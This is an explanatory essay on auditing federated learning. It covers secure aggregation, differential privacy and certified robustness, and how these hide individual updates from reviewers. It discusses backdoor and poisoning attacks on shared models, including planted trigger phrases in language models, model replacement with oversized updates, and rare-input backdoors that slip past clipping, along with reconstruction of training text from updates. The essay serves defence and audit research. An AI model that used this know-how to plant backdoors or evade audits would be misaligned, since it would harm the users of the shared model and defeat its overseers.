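# Auditing model updates the developer is never allowed to see

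## How devices train a shared model, and what a reviewer can no longer see

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones or the computers of hospitals and banks. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the change that training made to the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model does). A central server combines the updates from many devices into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. Text typed on phones is very useful for training a program to predict the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages, so there is good reason not to copy it to a data centre. Google later trained its phone keyboard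 this way.

Researchers have since found that an update can expose the data used to compute it, and they have added protections that hide updates from the developer. These protections also make it harder to judge whether the finished model is safe. Some devices may hold faulty data, and an attacker may control others. A reviewer, whether inside or outside the developer, would ordinarily want to inspect the training data and each device's update, but a well-protected federated system hides both.

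### One round of training

Training goes round by round. The server picks some of the available devices at random and sends them the current weights. On phones this is a small fraction of the whole: Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, suggest 10,000 out of 10 million. Each chosen device then runs gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the model's error, for one or more passes over its own data. It subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended with, and the difference is its update. The server takes a weighted average of the updates, in which devices with more data count for more:

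new weights = old weights + Σ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the update of device k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that device, and n is the total across the devices in the round. Suppose the model has a single weight, currently 10, and three devices with equal amounts of data compute the updates 2, −1 and 5. The average is 2, so the next round starts from 12.

This procedure is called federated averaging. Its main attraction was that devices could report less often, because each takes many training steps before reporting. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with reporting after every step. It was not obvious that averaging would work. When they averaged two digit-recognising networks, the result was bad if the networks had started from different random weights, but better than either network if they had started from the same weights. In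 federated averaging, every device in a round starts from the same weights.

### Adapters

Training a large language model this way requires a shortcut. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps three extra numbers in memory for every weight it changes, and each device would have to send back an update as large as the model. To avoid both problems, a device can train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the large model stays fixed. In a common kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W stays fixed and the device trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, B and A together hold 32,768, less than 1 percent as many. For the language model RoBERTa-large, *FedQuad* (2025) reports that a device sends 6 megabytes per round with LoRA and 1,355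 megabytes without it.

Memory is the harder limit, because the fixed model must stay on the device and every training step runs through it. *Memory-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Layer Pruning* (2025) reports that LoRA training of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights takes 26.9 gigabytes, but the devices have at most 12. For a 3-billion-weight model, the fixed weights took 89.6 percent of the memory and the adapter 0.027 percent. *FedQuad* reports that intermediate results take up most of the memory in the much smaller RoBERTa-large, where the adapter's share is also small.

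Compression has since let phones train larger models. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained an adapter for a 3-billion-weight model on an iPhone 17 Pro, using about 4.1 gigabytes of memory. They stored the model at 4 bits per weight and recomputed intermediate results instead of keeping them. Training on 405 records of one user's history took 1.74 hours and used 47 percent of a battery charge.

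That phone trained only for itself, but *EdgeFlowerTune* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran federated rounds on four types of Android phone and a small Nvidia board, with 10 of 100 participants taking part in each round. A model with half a billion weights went from 63.2 to 77.7 percent correct on a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 72.0 percent when devices trained alone. With a 1-billion-weight model, every method ran out of memory except one that leaves most of the model on the server. So federated fine-tuning works on phones, but for now with models far smaller than the ones people usually worry about in AI safety. Hospitals and banks with their own servers have room for larger models.

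### Why anyone hides an update

Keeping data on the device does not fully protect it, because updates can reveal it. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that if a simple model has one weight for each word in its vocabulary, the weights that change show which words the user typed. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token from shared gradients, which are the updates of a single training step.

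*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server can rebuild training text almost perfectly from adapter updates, which had seemed like a partial remedy because a smaller update carries less information. The paper tests a curious server, one that follows the protocol but analyzes everything it receives. The server had full access to the fixed model and saw each device's adapter update. It rebuilt text from batches of up to 128 examples, on models as large as the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The reconstructions scored above 99 out of 100 on ROUGE, which counts the words and word pairs that two texts share.

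Their result is for bottleneck adapters, which are small extra layers, and they say the attack would not directly apply to other kinds of adapter. The evidence on LoRA here comes from image models. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that LoRA does not prevent leakage by itself, although the server in their setting also had the devices train an extra component. An adapter update's small size is not enough reason to treat it as harmless.

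### Adding up numbers that nobody may see

The server needs only the sum of the updates, though, so Bonawitz and colleagues built secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the sum without revealing any individual update.

The three devices from before hold the updates 2, −1 and 5. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, called a mask, which the first device adds to its update and the second subtracts from its own. Devices 1 and 2 share the mask 7, devices 1 and 3 share −4, and devices 2 and 3 share 10.

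| Device | Update | Effect of the masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +7 and −4 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | −7 and +10 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | +4 and −10 | −1 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 5, 2 and −1. These sum to 6, as the true updates do, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server divides the sum by three and moves the weight by 2, as it would have done with unmasked updates.

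Masks this small would still leave hints, since a very large number sent would suggest a large update. The real protocol therefore draws each mask uniformly from the whole numbers below some limit R and lets all sums wrap round at R, like hours on a clock. With R at 100, device 3 would send 99 instead of −1, and the total would be 106, which wraps round to 6. Each number sent is then equally likely to be any value in the range. A real update has millions of entries, and the device rounds and masks each one.

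Phones also lose their connections. If device 3 disappears after the masks are settled, the server holds 5 + 2 = 7, although the two remaining updates sum to 1. The extra 6 comes from the masks −4 and 10, which device 3 would have cancelled. To prepare for this, devices exchange encrypted fragments of their secrets in advance, so that enough of the remaining devices can jointly restore the missing masks. But if device 3 were merely slow, its masked number would arrive after the server had learned its masks, and the server could work out device 3's update, 5. Each device therefore adds a second, private mask. For any given device, the others will help remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

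Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, with about a thousand devices and a million entries, each device sends only 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The protocol still works if up to a third of the devices drop out. The server's work grows faster than the traffic as devices are added, because every device shares a mask with every other. *DisAgg* (2026) describes how a successor called SecAgg+ pairs each device with only a few neighbours, which reduces the server's work from the order of N² to N log N for N devices. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) notes that the original protocol stays secure when an attacker controls up to a third of the devices and watches everything on the server. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that secure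 aggregation alone does not protect users from a server that departs from the protocol.

### Differential privacy

An honest sum can still give someone away. If one person in a group typed a rare name, the sum reveals that somebody did, and a language model trained on it may later reproduce the name. Differential privacy limits this kind of exposure with a mathematical guarantee. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, brought it to federated averaging. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let d and d′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks all the data of one user. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

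Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

If a user takes part, the probability of any outcome can rise by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small δ. The same limit applies if the user stays out, because the two datasets in the inequality can be swapped. The definition covers a user's whole history because one person may type the same secret many times, which would make protection for single sentences too weak.

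Clipping and random noise together provide the guarantee. Each device first clips its update Δ by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖Δ‖), where C is a set bound and ‖Δ‖ is the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If C is 15, an update of length 60 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and an update of length 10 stays the same. Clipping limits how far any one device can move the average to a known amount. The server then adds random noise from a bell curve, scaled to that amount, to obscure each device's contribution.

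In the main experiment of the 2017 paper, on public text from 763,430 users, the bound was 15 and each round averaged about 5,000 updates. One user could therefore move the average by about 15/5,000, or 0.003, and the noise on each weight also had a standard deviation of 0.003. The model predicted 17.5 percent of next words correctly, practically the same as a model trained without protection, but training took about 60 times the computation. The guarantee was ε = 4.6, with δ at one in a billion. This is weaker than it may sound, since e^4.6 is about 100. With 100 million users, the same computation would give a stronger guarantee of ε = 1.2, and e^1.2 is a little over 3. Chen and colleagues tested differential privacy against their reconstruction of text from adapters. It worked better than the alternative they tested, but it seriously damaged the model.

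Clipping also helps defend against attacks, and this use matters more to a reviewer. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) notes that differential privacy bounds each participant's influence over the shared model, which hinders model replacement, in which one oversized update outweighs all the others. The bound holds only if every device clips its update, and under secure aggregation the server cannot inspect individual updates to check.

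### What a reviewer would be looking for

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, while performance on other inputs stays normal. *Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes backdoored image classifiers that mislabel pictures carrying a particular mark and label all others correctly. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a medical assistant. One hospital's data contain a backdoor, and the assistant refuses to answer a question about migraine treatment that includes the trigger phrase. The researchers planted this backdoor deliberately as a test, but they point out that placeholder text or a broken data pipeline could cause a similar fault without an attacker.

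To catch such things, a safety reviewer normally reads the data, inspects each update, tests the result, and traces any fault to its source. The table shows how the layers of protection affect these four steps. Each row adds to the one above it, except the last, which describes a separate arrangement.

| Arrangement | Read the data | Inspect each update | Test the result | Trace a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
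| Federated learning alone | No | Yes | Yes | To a device |
| Plus secure aggregation | No | No, only the sum | Yes | To a round at best |
| Plus differential privacy | No | No, only the sum | Yes, on a slightly noisy model | To a round at best, with less evidence left in the model |
| Personal adapter that stays on the device | No | No | No | No |

A reviewer cannot read the data, even before any cryptography is added. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Google call manual inspection of raw data "an essential tool" and list six jobs that engineers use it for, including checking random examples before training, looking at the cases a model gets wrong, and finding groups of people whom the training data leave out. As a substitute, they train a second model, with differential privacy, to generate artificial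 examples that resemble the hidden data.

One simulation introduced a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences. An engineer would have noticed a jump in unknown words but could not have looked at them. The second model's most probable unknown words were "i have" and "i am", which reveals the bug. This method helps find faults that affect many devices, but it should help little with poisoned data on one device, because differential privacy is designed to hide any one user's data.

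Secure aggregation prevents inspection of individual updates, as does summing them inside sealed hardware that releases only the total. Many defences against backdoors compare updates with one another and discard or outvote the odd ones. A simple version takes the median of the updates for each weight, so that a single extreme value cannot drag the result with it. The median of 2, −1 and 5 is 2, but nobody can compute it from their sum, 6. Aramoon and colleagues call secure aggregation a "double edged sword" for this reason, and *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* states that it makes the attack easier, since the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor tell who sent it.

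Even a reviewer who could see every update would find it hard to say which ones served a bad purpose, because honest updates vary a great deal. Aramoon and colleagues stress this variation, which arises because people's data differ and training is partly random. Inspecting each update is also hard to reconcile with the promise that led people to take part, since an update can reveal a lot about its owner.

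The server holds the combined model and can still test it on any input. But a backdoor is by definition a fault that ordinary tests miss.

*ProToken* shows that a fault can be traced to particular devices in plain federated learning. Because the combined model is a weighted average, the output of a layer, before its nonlinear step, is the same weighted average of what each device's version of that layer would produce from the same input. Gill and colleagues therefore run each device's version of a few late layers and score how strongly it pushes towards each word of the suspect answer. With 6 participants, across four small language models and four subjects, they identified the responsible devices with 98.62 percent accuracy on average. With 55 participants, accuracy stayed above 92 percent. The test was favourable because it covered only answers that a planted backdoor had produced. A larger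 problem is that the method needs each device's own model, which the server never has under secure aggregation. Gill and colleagues count the method as respecting privacy because it touches no raw data, but that is a weak assurance when updates can be turned back into text.

Differential privacy limits what a reviewer can learn by the remaining route, working backwards from the finished model. If a reviewer could show from the model alone, with near certainty, that a particular device took part, the models trained with and without that device would differ by more than the inequality allows. The limit is loose at ε = 4.6 and fairly tight at 1.2. If the server could see the individual updates it averaged, differential privacy alone would not stop a reviewer from inspecting the server's copies.

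### An adapter that never leaves the phone

In the methods described so far, devices train a shared model that the developer ends up holding, but a personal adapter is trained on one phone and stays there. In the arrangement that Geyko and colleagues studied, a server first trains a general adapter on many people's records and merges it into the model, so every phone gets the same merged model. Each phone then trains a second adapter on its owner's history, which also stays on the phone. There are no training rounds, and the personal adapters are never summed or combined into one model.

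This protects privacy about as well as possible, but it puts even the result out of a reviewer's reach. The developer can test the shared model thoroughly, but the phone's owner uses that model plus an adapter nobody else has seen. The adapter makes a difference, since those trained on the phone improved personalisation as much as those trained on a server. Adapters can also be trained often, because training on short histories, with a median of 36 records, took a median of 3 minutes. The developer can still examine the shared model and the training program. A fault in one personal adapter also affects mainly the phone's owner, whereas a backdoor in a shared model reaches everyone who uses it.

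## What theory proves about hidden malicious updates

Differential privacy is meant to protect the people whose data train a model, but it also limits how much an attacker can corrupt the model. If one device's data can barely change the result, one malicious device can barely change it either. A reviewer can rely on this limit without seeing any updates, but in practice it is often too weak to be useful, and it depends on somebody clipping the malicious device's update.

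### From one device to several

The inequality that defines differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one device. To compare datasets that differ by k devices, change one device at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome, such as the model labelling a certain picture a bird, when no malicious device takes part. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of the same outcome with one and two malicious devices. The inequality holds at each step, so P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ. Putting the second into the first gives

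P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

and after k steps

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) · Pₖ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This property, called group privacy, also holds with P₀ and Pₖ swapped, so it limits how far malicious devices can raise a probability as well as lower it. The limit weakens quickly as the number of malicious devices grows. Leaving δ aside, at ε = 0.5 one device can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.65, two by at most 2.7, and ten by at most 148.

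The comparison is with a model trained without the malicious devices. If an attacker takes over a device that would otherwise have sent an honest update, that counts as two steps, one removal and one addition, under a guarantee that covers only adding or removing a device.

### A certificate for one prediction

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses group privacy to calculate how many malicious devices a prediction can withstand. Private training is random, so repeating it gives a slightly different model each time. For a given input, let F_A be the average confidence these models give to their top answer, A, and F_B their average confidence in the runner-up, B. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the averages obey the same inequality as probabilities.

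Leaving δ aside, k malicious devices can at worst divide F_A by e^(kε) and multiply F_B by e^(kε). Answer A stays on top as long as F_A / e^(kε) is larger than F_B · e^(kε). With δ put back in and the inequality solved for k, the prediction is safe for every k below

K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

Suppose F_A is 0.9, F_B is 0.05 and δ is negligible. The logarithm is then ln(0.9 / 0.05) = ln 18, or about 2.89. At ε = 0.5, K is also 2.89, so the certificate covers two malicious devices but not three:

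| Malicious devices | Lowest possible F_A | Highest possible F_B | Is A certain to stay on top? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | No |

A larger δ makes little difference here. With δ = 0.0029, which Xie and colleagues used for 200 devices, K falls to 2.81.

The certificate holds for any kind of attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, which is its great advantage over a defence tested only against known attacks. But it covers a number of devices rather than a share of them, so a certificate for two devices covers only two, whether the population is 200 or 100 million. A larger population helps only because it allows a smaller ε for the same accuracy. At ε = 1.2, the figure McMahan and colleagues calculated for 100 million users, K in this example is 1.2, so the certificate covers one device.

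A reviewer has only the models that training produced, which may already be poisoned. But group privacy limits the effect of removing k devices as well as adding them, so if A leads by enough in these models, it would also have led in models trained without the k malicious devices.

The averages F_A and F_B are harder to get because they are taken over many training runs, and a developer normally trains a model once. Each certificate also applies to a single input, so to rule out a backdoor this way, a reviewer would have to check inputs that contain the trigger, which the reviewer does not know. Xie and colleagues computed their certificates on clean test inputs.

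### What a production guarantee is worth

Developers often state their guarantees in terms of zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, defined with a single number, ρ. For an outcome y, let the privacy loss Z be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of y with a device's data and its probability without them. With δ = 0, ordinary differential privacy caps Z at ε for every outcome. zCDP allows larger losses but requires them to be rare, roughly as rare as under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Formally, M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all d and d′ that differ by one device and every α > 1,

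D_α(M(d) ‖ M(d′)) ≤ ρα

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions P and Q differ:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1 / (α − 1)) · ln Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α)

A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. The definition is convenient for training because bell-curve noise fits it exactly and the total ρ for successive computations is the sum of their individual values.

Bun and Steinke show that the chance of Z exceeding ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for λ gives the conversion to the usual form:

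ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

One production system has ρ = 0.215. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is 23.03 and ε is 0.215 + 2√4.95, or about 4.7. In the earlier example, K is now 2.89 / 9.3, or about 0.3, so the certificate does not cover even one malicious device. Covering one would require the top answer's average confidence to be about 11,000 times the runner-up's. For groups of six or more devices, the δ term in the group privacy inequality exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer limits any probability.

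Other production figures lead to the same result. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists seven models for Google's phone keyboard with ε between 5.13 and 9.56 at the same δ. With these values, K in the example would range from 0.28 down to 0.15.

The certificate is only a sufficient condition, so its failure doesn't show that an attack on such a model would succeed. In this example, it fails partly because converting ρ into ε loses information. Setting α = 2 in the definition of zCDP and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that one device can raise an average confidence F to at most e^ρ · √F. The runner-up can therefore rise from 0.05 to no more than 0.28. The same inequality in reverse shows that the top answer can fall from 0.9 to no less than 0.53, so A is safe against one added device.

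This argument also fails with two devices. Bun and Steinke prove that ρ grows to k²ρ for a group of k, which is 0.86 for two devices, enough that the runner-up could overtake. Xie and colleagues also derived a certificate from the Rényi divergence, but they found it more intricate and based their main results on ε. A more careful analysis of production guarantees might therefore cover a device or two, but probably not as many as a determined attacker could control.

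### Limits on an attack as a whole

Another theorem by Xie and colleagues concerns the overall success of an attack instead of a single prediction. It uses attack inefficacy, their term for the attacker's expected loss, which is low when the attack works. For a backdoor, this is the model's average error on inputs that contain the trigger, measured against the attacker's chosen answer.

According to the theorem, k malicious devices can reduce this cost by at most a factor of e^(kε), apart from a small allowance for δ. At ε = 0.5, two devices can cut the cost to no less than 37 percent of its original value, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least five devices. At ε = 4.7, the theorem guarantees only that about 1 percent of the cost remains against a single device, so it does not rule out that one device could cut the cost to a tenth.

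The theorem's protection also depends on the starting cost. If a model trained without any attacker already tends to give the attacker's preferred answer when the trigger is present, that cost is low and the theorem offers little protection.

### Stronger privacy helps, then hurts

In the theorem on attack inefficacy, a smaller ε always gives a better limit for the same starting cost, but it can weaken the guarantee for certified predictions. Reaching a smaller ε takes more noise, which makes the model less accurate and less confident and so brings F_A and F_B closer together. K has ε in its denominator, so a smaller ε would raise K if the gap between the two scores stayed the same, but K falls as that gap narrows.

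Xie and colleagues measured this on three tasks: telling handwritten zeros from ones, telling photos of airplanes from photos of birds, and judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. They simulated 200 devices for each image task and 805 for the tweets, and trained 1,000 models for each setting to estimate the average confidence. On each task, as ε fell, the number of malicious devices they could certify against first rose and then dropped.

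| Task | ε that certified against the most devices | Accuracy at about that ε | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.63 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Airplanes and birds | 0.15 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Tweets | 0.22 | 55.3% | 64.3% |

The digits had the best results, with certificates against about four malicious devices and little loss of accuracy. Lowering ε further, to 0.28, reduced accuracy to 72.8 percent. On the other two tasks, the ε that was best for certification produced a poor model. The tweet classifier was only 5 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. Results were also worse when data differed more between devices, as people's data usually does.

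In another experiment on airplanes and birds, the researchers compared the certificates with the damage done by actual attacks. With two malicious devices and ε = 0.32, they could certify correct predictions on 48.5 percent of test images. This fell to 21.9 percent with three devices and to zero with ten. But when ten devices attacked, the private models still classified 82 to 87 percent of images correctly across all four privacy levels and all four attacks. The accuracy of ordinary federated averaging fell to about 51 percent under two of the attacks, a backdoor and a label-flipping attack, both with oversized updates. Clipping and noise evidently protected the model against these attacks much better than the theorem can prove, though a stronger attack might close some of the gap.

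Producing the certificates also weakens the privacy guarantee, because every extra training run uses the private data again. In one setting, 70 models with ε = 0.145 each had a combined ε of about 10. Those models were enough to certify against about four devices, but only with 80 percent confidence. A developer who wanted certificates for a real model would have to give up much of the privacy that the certificates depend on.

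### The certificate needs someone to clip

All of these results assume that a malicious device cannot avoid clipping. Xie and colleagues assume a trusted server that receives every update, clips it and then adds noise to the sum. In experiments, multiplying the attackers' updates by 50 or 100 made almost no difference.

The researchers also studied guarantees that cover single training examples instead of whole devices. Here, each device clips and adds noise itself, and the attacker may alter the data but has to run the training program as written. Even with this restriction on the attacker, the guarantee covered only roughly 12 poisoned digits at an ε of about 0.4, compared with about 1,250 under the guarantee for whole devices.

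Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip individual updates, so the devices have to. In the two keyboard models that Xu and colleagues trained this way, each phone clips its own update before masking it. They state that their guarantee "holds for all well-behaved clients", meaning devices that follow the program. That is reasonable for privacy, since a phone that runs the proper program does get the protection. But a malicious phone can skip the clipping, so when updates are hidden, even a very small ε does not limit what such a phone can do to the model unless something else enforces the clipping bound.

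### When the server is not trusted

If users don't want to rely on the server to add the noise either, each device can add noise to its own update before sending it. This is called local differential privacy. The server still sees each noisy update separately, so it can compare updates and discard outliers, which secure aggregation would prevent, but the noise makes outliers harder to detect. For example, if three honest devices send 2, −1 and 5 and a malicious one sends 30, the 30 is easy to spot, but not if each honest device first adds noise with a standard deviation of 30.

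Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* that some of this loss in accuracy is unavoidable. Privacy and robustness conflict when the server is not trusted, although they cite earlier work showing that the two help each other when it is.

Their setting has n devices with m training examples each, and a model with d weights. Up to f devices, fewer than half, may send anything at all, and nobody knows which ones they are. The server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. Everything that an honest device sends must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for each of its examples. G measures how much the honest devices' data differ, through the spread of the gradients they compute. The error ϱ is how far the final model's average loss on the honest devices' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Up to constants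 and logarithmic factors, any method that is both private and robust in this sense must have an error of at least

ϱ ≳ d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

| Part of the error | What causes it |
|---|---|
| d / (ε²nm²) | Privacy alone. Noise enters each of the d weights, and averaging over n devices removes only some of it. |
| (f/n) · G² | Robustness alone. The server cannot tell a malicious device from an honest one with unusual data. |
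| (f/n) · 1 / (ε²m²) | The combination. It disappears if there are no malicious devices, or if nobody needs privacy. |

The proof of the combined cost uses the simple problem of estimating an average. One device has real data, f devices have data that are all −1, and the other n − f − 1 devices have data that are all +1. Any n − f devices could be the honest ones, so a robust method's answer has to be close to the average of every group of that size. The answer must therefore also be close to the real device's average, with an error of at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times ϱ. But differential privacy prevents anyone from learning a single device's average too precisely, so ϱ cannot be very small.

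The complete formula holds only under strict conditions. With 100 devices and 1,000 examples each, the theorem requires ε below about 0.007, although the combined term by itself requires only ε below 1. Allouah and colleagues say they could drop the conditions by accepting a somewhat weaker bound.

Combining privacy with protection against malicious devices adds an error of at least f/d times the error from privacy alone, where f is the number of malicious devices and d is the number of weights. With ten malicious devices and a million weights, this minimum is 100,000 times smaller than the error from privacy. Common ways of combining updates have much weaker guarantees. For the median of each weight, the proven upper limit on the added error is d times larger than the minimum, or ten times the error from privacy in this example.

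They therefore designed a method whose error nearly matches the lower bound. Each device clips its gradients, adds noise and smooths the result over successive steps. The server then checks every possible group of n − f devices, averages the updates from the group that agrees best (the one whose largest variance in any direction is smallest), and ignores the rest. For a class of well-behaved problems (smooth and strongly convex losses), the error matches the lower bound except for a factor of ln(1/δ) in the privacy part. However, with 100 devices, ten of them malicious, the server would have to check about 17 trillion groups at every step.

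For a safety reviewer, the definition of robustness is a bigger limitation. ϱ measures average loss on honest devices' data, where a backdoored model performs normally, so a method could meet the bound and still let a backdoor through. The theorem applies to sabotage that makes the model worse overall and gives no guarantee about rare inputs.

### Later refinements

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) makes the approach practical to compute and less damaging to accuracy. Each pair of devices shares a secret random seed, as in secure aggregation, and uses it to generate noise that one device adds and the other subtracts. Each device also adds a little noise of its own. Together, the noise heavily obscures each update, but most of it cancels in the average. To combine the updates, the server repeatedly finds the direction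 in which they vary most and gives less weight to the devices responsible. This takes at most 2f rounds, where f is the maximum number of malicious devices, instead of a search through trillions of groups. The server still has to assume a value for f.

The noise that an honest device shares with a malicious one may not cancel, so the error grows with the number of malicious devices, f. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of differing data, the error is f + 1 times the error with a trusted server. With purely local noise, it is n times the trusted-server error, where n is the total number of devices. For 100 devices, five of them malicious, these factors are 6 and 100.

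In simulations with those numbers, the method reached 83 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 72 percent on pictures of clothing, as good as training with a trusted server and no attack. Training with purely local noise barely got above 30 percent, even without malicious devices. If the malicious devices also passed their secrets to the server, accuracy on the digits fell by 8 percentage points. The experiments used very weak privacy, with ε at 27.8 for the digits and 39.6 for the clothing. At those levels, a factor of e^ε is too large to be a meaningful limit, so the experiments support the comparison between methods more than they show that the method can stay accurate under strong privacy.

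The 2023 trade-off concerns loss on the training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also applies to the generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. They found that adding noise widens this gap when privacy is weak, because the noise gives malicious updates more room to pass as honest ones. When privacy is strong, adding noise narrows the gap and eventually closes it.

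The turn occurs because the worst attack in the proof works only if the malicious devices can tell whether a particular example is in an honest device's data, and enough noise makes this impossible. The proof assumes a powerful attacker that can read everything honest devices send to the server. In simulations with seven devices, one of them malicious in the main runs, the gap grew and then shrank as noise increased. This pattern was clear for simple models but harder to interpret for a small neural network.

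More noise would therefore seem to solve the problem only at a level of privacy where the model may learn very little, because the loss on the training data keeps rising. Boudou and colleagues note that practical systems usually operate where privacy is weak and extra noise makes both kinds of error worse. They conclude that private, robust and accurate training is "fundamentally constrained" under these assumptions and suggest changing them, for example by using cryptography to limit what a malicious device can send.

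## Simulated attacks on small models

A theorem that allows for every possible attack can make a system look weaker than it is, so researchers also simulate attacks. They divide a public dataset among hundreds or thousands of simulated devices, make some of them malicious and test the combined model, which is usually a small image classifier. Since 2018, researchers have used such simulations to argue about how many malicious devices it takes to plant a backdoor, and whether anyone could realistically control that many.

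### One update that outweighs the rest

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced an attack called model replacement in 2018. A single oversized update from one malicious device made the combined model give the attacker's answer on all of the targeted inputs. In a simulation of word prediction with 80,000 users, 8 malicious devices were enough to make the backdoor work half the time. An attacker who could only alter training data needed 400 devices to get the same result.

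Clipping removes this advantage. With n equally weighted updates and a bound of C, one device can move the model by at most C/n. With 30 devices in a round and a bound of 3, the limit is 0.1. Without clipping, the same device could send an update of length 300 and move the model by 10.

With clipping, if a share s of the devices in a round are malicious, together they can move the model by at most s · C, however many devices take part. An attacker who might otherwise need only one device in one round therefore needs either a sizeable share of the devices or many rounds. Steps of 0.1 can add up to 10 over 100 rounds if honest updates do nothing to reverse them.

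### What clipping stops

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 devices in each round. They assumed that the attacker knew the clipping bound and stayed within it. The backdoor was meant to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones.

They compared two shares of malicious devices. At 3.3 percent, or about 112 devices, one malicious device took part in every round. At 0.33 percent, or about 11 devices, one took part every tenth round. The backdoor depended heavily on this share and worked less well below 1 percent. They then varied the bound, keeping the share at 3.3 percent:

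| Clipping bound | Most that one device can move the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | The backdoor worked |
| 5 | 0.17 | The backdoor worked, but adding noise weakened it |
| 3 | 0.10 | Clipping alone stopped the backdoor |

The bound of 3 barely affected ordinary accuracy, because about 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. The noise also did little harm to accuracy. Sun and colleagues added it only to disrupt the backdoor, so it was much weaker than a meaningful privacy guarantee normally requires.

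Unlike in earlier work, some honest devices in their set-up held correctly labelled examples of the same sevens. This helped the defender, because those devices' updates kept correcting the error. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied that backdoors on inputs that are rare in honest users' data could take hold with only 0.5 to 1 percent of devices malicious, despite clipping and weak noise.

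*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) showed that these findings are compatible by testing backdoors on both common and rare inputs. Photo and text datasets contain many unusual examples, such as cars seen from odd angles, and a model has to memorise some of them to perform well. If only one device in a round holds examples of a certain kind, the model learns about them from that device alone and can pick up a wrong label as easily as a right one.

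When the backdoor targeted common inputs, clipping stopped every one-round attack tested. It also stopped a malicious device that took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Without clipping, that device had kept the backdoor working more than 95 percent of the time on handwriting and more than 80 percent on photos. Clipping had only a limited effect on backdoors that targeted rare inputs. This is a problem for reviewers, because their test sets are also least likely to contain rare inputs.

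The right bound also depends on the attack. Lycklama and colleagues used a bound of 1 against a newer attack on handwriting recognition, while Sun and colleagues had succeeded with a bound three times as large. The models also differed, so the two bounds are not strictly comparable, but a developer should not assume that a bound from an old experiment is still tight enough.

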